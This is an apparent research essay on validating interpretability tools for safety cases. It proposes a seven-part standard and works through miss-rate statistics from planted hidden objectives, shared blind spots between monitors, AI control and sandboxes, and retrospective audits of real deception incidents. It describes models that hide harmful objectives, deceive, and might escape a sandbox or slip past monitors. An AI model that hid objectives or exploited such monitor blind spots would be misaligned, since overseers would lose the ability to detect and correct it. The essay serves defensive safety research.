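In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected such scans to be a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted to look inside models because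 he thought their behaviour was poor evidence about deceit, and wrote that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

Lindsey's assessment, published four weeks before 2027, falls well short of that goal, but it doesn't refute Amodei's longer-term forecast, which still has years left.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once accepted the argument for relying on interpretability but later rejected it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He says that people who distrust behavioural tests overlook equally serious problems with interpretability. Its methods make errors, researchers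 have no ground truth to check them against, and showing that a model contains no deception is much harder than finding some.

One reader replied to Nanda that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough to rule out deception, because a developer could run only the understood part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations accounted for only about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they covered. A further objection was that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that is missing from its labels, for example in the exact strengths of its latents, so running the "understood" part could preserve the hidden behaviour.

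Amodei and Nanda could both be right, because a tool that finds most problems in current models might still be far from 99.9% reliable on a superintelligent one. Nanda also makes an exception for research done by large numbers of advanced AI systems, because he doesn't feel able to predict its results.

For a safety case, the more important difference is between finding a problem and finding none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may "demonstrate" misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." This seems right for current tools. When NLA explanations suggested that some of Claude's training data was mismatched, researchers could check the data. If the explanations had suggested nothing, researchers would have had nothing to check, and confidence in the result would have depended on the tool's miss rate.

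### A proposed standard

These seven requirements apply when a developer uses interpretability to argue that something is absent. They combine many published ideas with some new proposals.

1. State the exact claim. Shanklin and colleagues ask for this in explanations generally, and Long describes a similar step for whole systems. "The model is aligned" is too vague to test. "This audit would reveal an objective of sabotaging code" is testable. A new proposal is to add what the developer would do differently if the claim were false.
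2. List the assumptions of the method and the test side by side. Lin and Liu ask for a numbered list of the assumptions behind a causal claim. Adding the test's assumptions, and marking those it shares with the method, is a new proposal.
3. Include a test that the method could fail if its main assumption were false. Lin and Liu ask researchers to test each core assumption or say what would count against it. The new condition is that at least one such test must not share the assumption.
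4. Report null controls and simple baselines, as Korznikov and colleagues and Google DeepMind recommend in different settings. The new condition is that both should use the same task and the same scoring as the safety case.
5. Use blind planted cases made by people independent of the tool's developers. Auditing games supply the design, Taylor and colleagues the practice of including innocent models, and Szablewski and colleagues the advice to plant behaviours in several ways. Requiring independent organisers is a new proposal, in the spirit of OpenAI's dissent reports.
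6. Fix thresholds in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to specify their question and measure of error first. The new proposal is that reviewers should also receive the pass mark, the number of cases and the rule for counting a detection before testing begins.
7. Retest when the model changes. Long points out that safety assurance continues until the system goes out of use, and OpenAI's guidelines provide for pausing training when a case no longer holds. Repeating the interpretability tests after further training, or after a change in the tool, is a new proposal.

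The second requirement takes little work and can expose a circular argument before anyone runs an experiment. For the NLA, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | NLA | Reconstruction score | Blind planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that rebuilds an activation describes it truly | Relies on it | Relies on it | Test it |
| The chosen layer contains the objective | Relies on it | Relies on it | Test it |
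| Planted objectives resemble natural ones | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it | Rely on it |

The first two rows show why a good reconstruction score can't support the audit. The third shows that planted cases also rely on an assumption, but the NLA doesn't rely on it, so an error in that assumption would be less likely to favour this tool.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is a useful model for the fourth requirement. It tested whether individual neurons, chosen without labelled training data, could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer might therefore have a reason to use neurons when labelled examples are unavailable, but would otherwise probably choose a classifier.

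A baseline comparison can also be unfair to interpretability. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one reader points out that AI companies train their commercial models heavily to appear friendly, while researchers put much less effort into the outputs of models with planted behaviours. Asking questions may therefore work better on the planted models than on a commercial one. AuditBench dealt with part of this by training its models not to confess, but interpretability tools helped less on the more strictly trained models, so the bias isn't always against interpretability.

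The sixth requirement matters because small choices, such as how many references to an evaluation it takes to flag a response, can decide the result. A developer who could change this number after seeing the results could require one reference when testing the tool's sensitivity and five when declaring a model clean. If the rule were fixed in advance, the developer would have to use the same number both times.

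### What thirty detections out of thirty establish

Suppose independent organisers plant hidden objectives in 30 models, and the tool reveals all 30. The observed miss rate is zero, but a tool with a true miss rate of a few per cent could easily have the same result. If the tool misses a fraction m of such cases, the chance of detecting 30 in a row is (1 − m)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

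(1 − m)^30 = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the developer can say, with 95% confidence, that the tool misses no more than about 9.5% of such cases. A single miss in 30 would raise the bound to about 14.9%. Tighter bounds take many more cases:

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last row corresponds roughly to Nanda's 99.9%.

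The formula assumes that each case is an independent draw from the cases the developer cares about. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 planted behaviours. If a tool found the planted behaviour in every model, the bound would be 5.2% if all 56 models were independent cases. If success depended only on the behaviour, there would be just 14 independent cases, and the bound would be 19.3%. In a safety case, developers should therefore count cases by what could make the tool fail, which may be the kind of objective, the training method or the layer.

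A more serious problem is that real objectives may be unlike the planted ones. Suppose the 9.5% bound is correct for objectives like those planted, but one in five real objectives is of another kind that the tool never detects. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 1, or about 28%. Planting more objectives of the same kind would barely help, because the tool would still miss every objective of the other kind.

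Detections also mean little without innocent models, because a tool that flagged every model would detect 30 out of 30. If the organisers include 30 innocent models and the tool flags none, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on its false-alarm rate.

The miss rate determines how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the audit that a model has a harmful objective, and that models without one get a clean result 90% of the time. If the tool misses 9.5% of harmful objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.2%. If it misses half, the chance falls only to 5.8%. If it misses 90%, the chance stays at 10%, because models with and without harmful objectives get clean results equally often. A developer who knows the miss rate only for planted objectives can't tell which of these results applies to objectives that arise naturally.

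### Two tools with the same blind spot

Developers can try to make up for unreliable tools by using several. Nanda recommends combining imperfect defences, with interpretability adding "de-correlated signal", meaning that it doesn't fail in the same cases as other methods. If two tools each miss 10% of hidden objectives and their errors are unrelated, together they will miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 8% of objectives fall in a blind spot where both tools always fail. For each tool to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 2.2% of the rest, because 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022 ≈ 0.10. If their errors outside the blind spot are unrelated, both tools miss

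0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.080

or 8% of all objectives. Each tool is exactly as good as before, but the pair misses eight times as many cases as the multiplication suggested. The second tool has reduced the miss rate only from 10% to 8%.

Two tools that read the same layer would both miss objectives that don't show up there. Tools that seem unrelated can also share a blind spot. Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that monitoring written reasoning and probing activations for concepts defined in words both fail if a model's language doesn't reflect its computation.

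Multiplying the tools' error bounds is also a mistake when the evidence comes from planted cases. If two tools each detect the same 30 out of 30 planted objectives, the upper bound on each tool's miss rate is 9.5%. The upper bound on how often both miss the same objective is also 9.5%, not the 0.9% that multiplying gives, because the organisers have tested the pair on only 30 cases. The developer can justify a smaller figure only with separate evidence that the tools' errors are unrelated.

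Better practice is to run both tools on the same planted cases and report how often both fail. In the example with the 8% blind spot, 30 randomly chosen objectives would have about a 92% chance of including at least one that both tools miss, compared with about 26% if the tools' errors were unrelated. The test can reveal the blind spot only if some of the planted cases fall within it. Organisers could make this more likely by planting objectives that violate assumptions the tools share, for instance by training some models so that the objective is hard to read at the usual layer. They should score these difficult cases separately, because including them in the random sample would inflate its miss rate.

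### Is the standard worth the cost?

All this would take far more work than computing a reconstruction score. Independent organisers would have to build dozens of models, auditors would have to investigate them without knowing the answers, and someone would have to repeat the work when the model changes. Planting harmful objectives in copies of a very capable model might also be dangerous. Harmless habits would be safer to plant, but they are less like the objectives a developer worries about.

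The work of meeting these requirements is easier to justify if they depend on how the evidence will be used. A tool that only suggests leads doesn't need to meet the full standard, because investigators can check the leads. Neither does a monitor that adds a little protection behind stronger defences. The full standard should apply when a developer wants to count the fact that a tool found nothing as evidence of safety. The developer can drop that claim if testing it would take too much work.

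Researchers can already do some of this work, such as building a set of models like AuditBench's or running Korznikov and colleagues' null controls. A developer could run most planted cases on smaller models and a few on copies of the model it wants to release. This would provide weaker support for the last of the four narrower claims, that the tool works equally well on the model being released, and the developer should state that in the safety case. Retesting after every training step would be impractical, but a developer could retest at fixed points in training and before each release.

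Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects that pressure to continue AI development will produce safety cases that let companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. A validation test that nearly every tool can pass could easily be used as evidence in such a case. Fixed thresholds and outside organisers make this harder, but they can't prevent it if the developer chooses an easy threshold and nobody has the power to object.

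### Deception without an answer key

Westover's deeper objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The objection is hard to answer for hidden deception because researchers lack ground truth, and the objectives they plant in models to supply it may not resemble those that arise by accident. Models that hide their objectives well may also be the ones nobody has managed to study.

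This may mean that no interpretability tool can now meet the standard for the claim "this model is not deceptive". The standard can still be useful, because a developer who can't meet it would have to narrow the claim, perhaps to "the tool found no objective of the kinds tested", and support the rest of the safety case in another way. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as doubting that anything else can guarantee the absence of deception either. If he is right, a safety case that requires such a guarantee should fail, and lowering the standard for interpretability would only hide the reason for the failure.

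Other safety cases don't need the guarantee. In a reply to Nanda, one reader describes research on AI control, which usually assumes that tests for deception don't work and relies on limits to what the AI can do. For the coding agent, the developer could replace "it has no hidden harmful objective" with "it couldn't do unacceptable harm even if it had one". The evidence would then concern the sandbox, the agent's permissions and the people who check its work. An NLA could still raise an alarm, but the case wouldn't depend on the absence of one. The new claim may also be false, since a capable agent might escape the sandbox, but outsiders can test it by trying to make the agent break out.

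Real incidents, where nobody planted the deception, could provide some of the missing answers. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines require developers to keep tamper-proof records of how agents behaved in training, testing and internal use. When an investigation establishes that a model deceived someone, researchers could run the tool on the records from before the discovery, using the version and thresholds the developer had at the time. They would mix in records from similar tasks where nothing went wrong, and give both to auditors without telling them which were which.

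This new proposal would work best for incidents that people discovered without the tool. If the tool exposed the deception, counting the case as a detection would be circular. Even the incidents discovered without it are a biased sample, because they include only deception that somebody caught. A tool might detect all of them and still miss kinds of deception that leave no trace in behaviour, so the results could lower confidence in a tool more easily than raise it.
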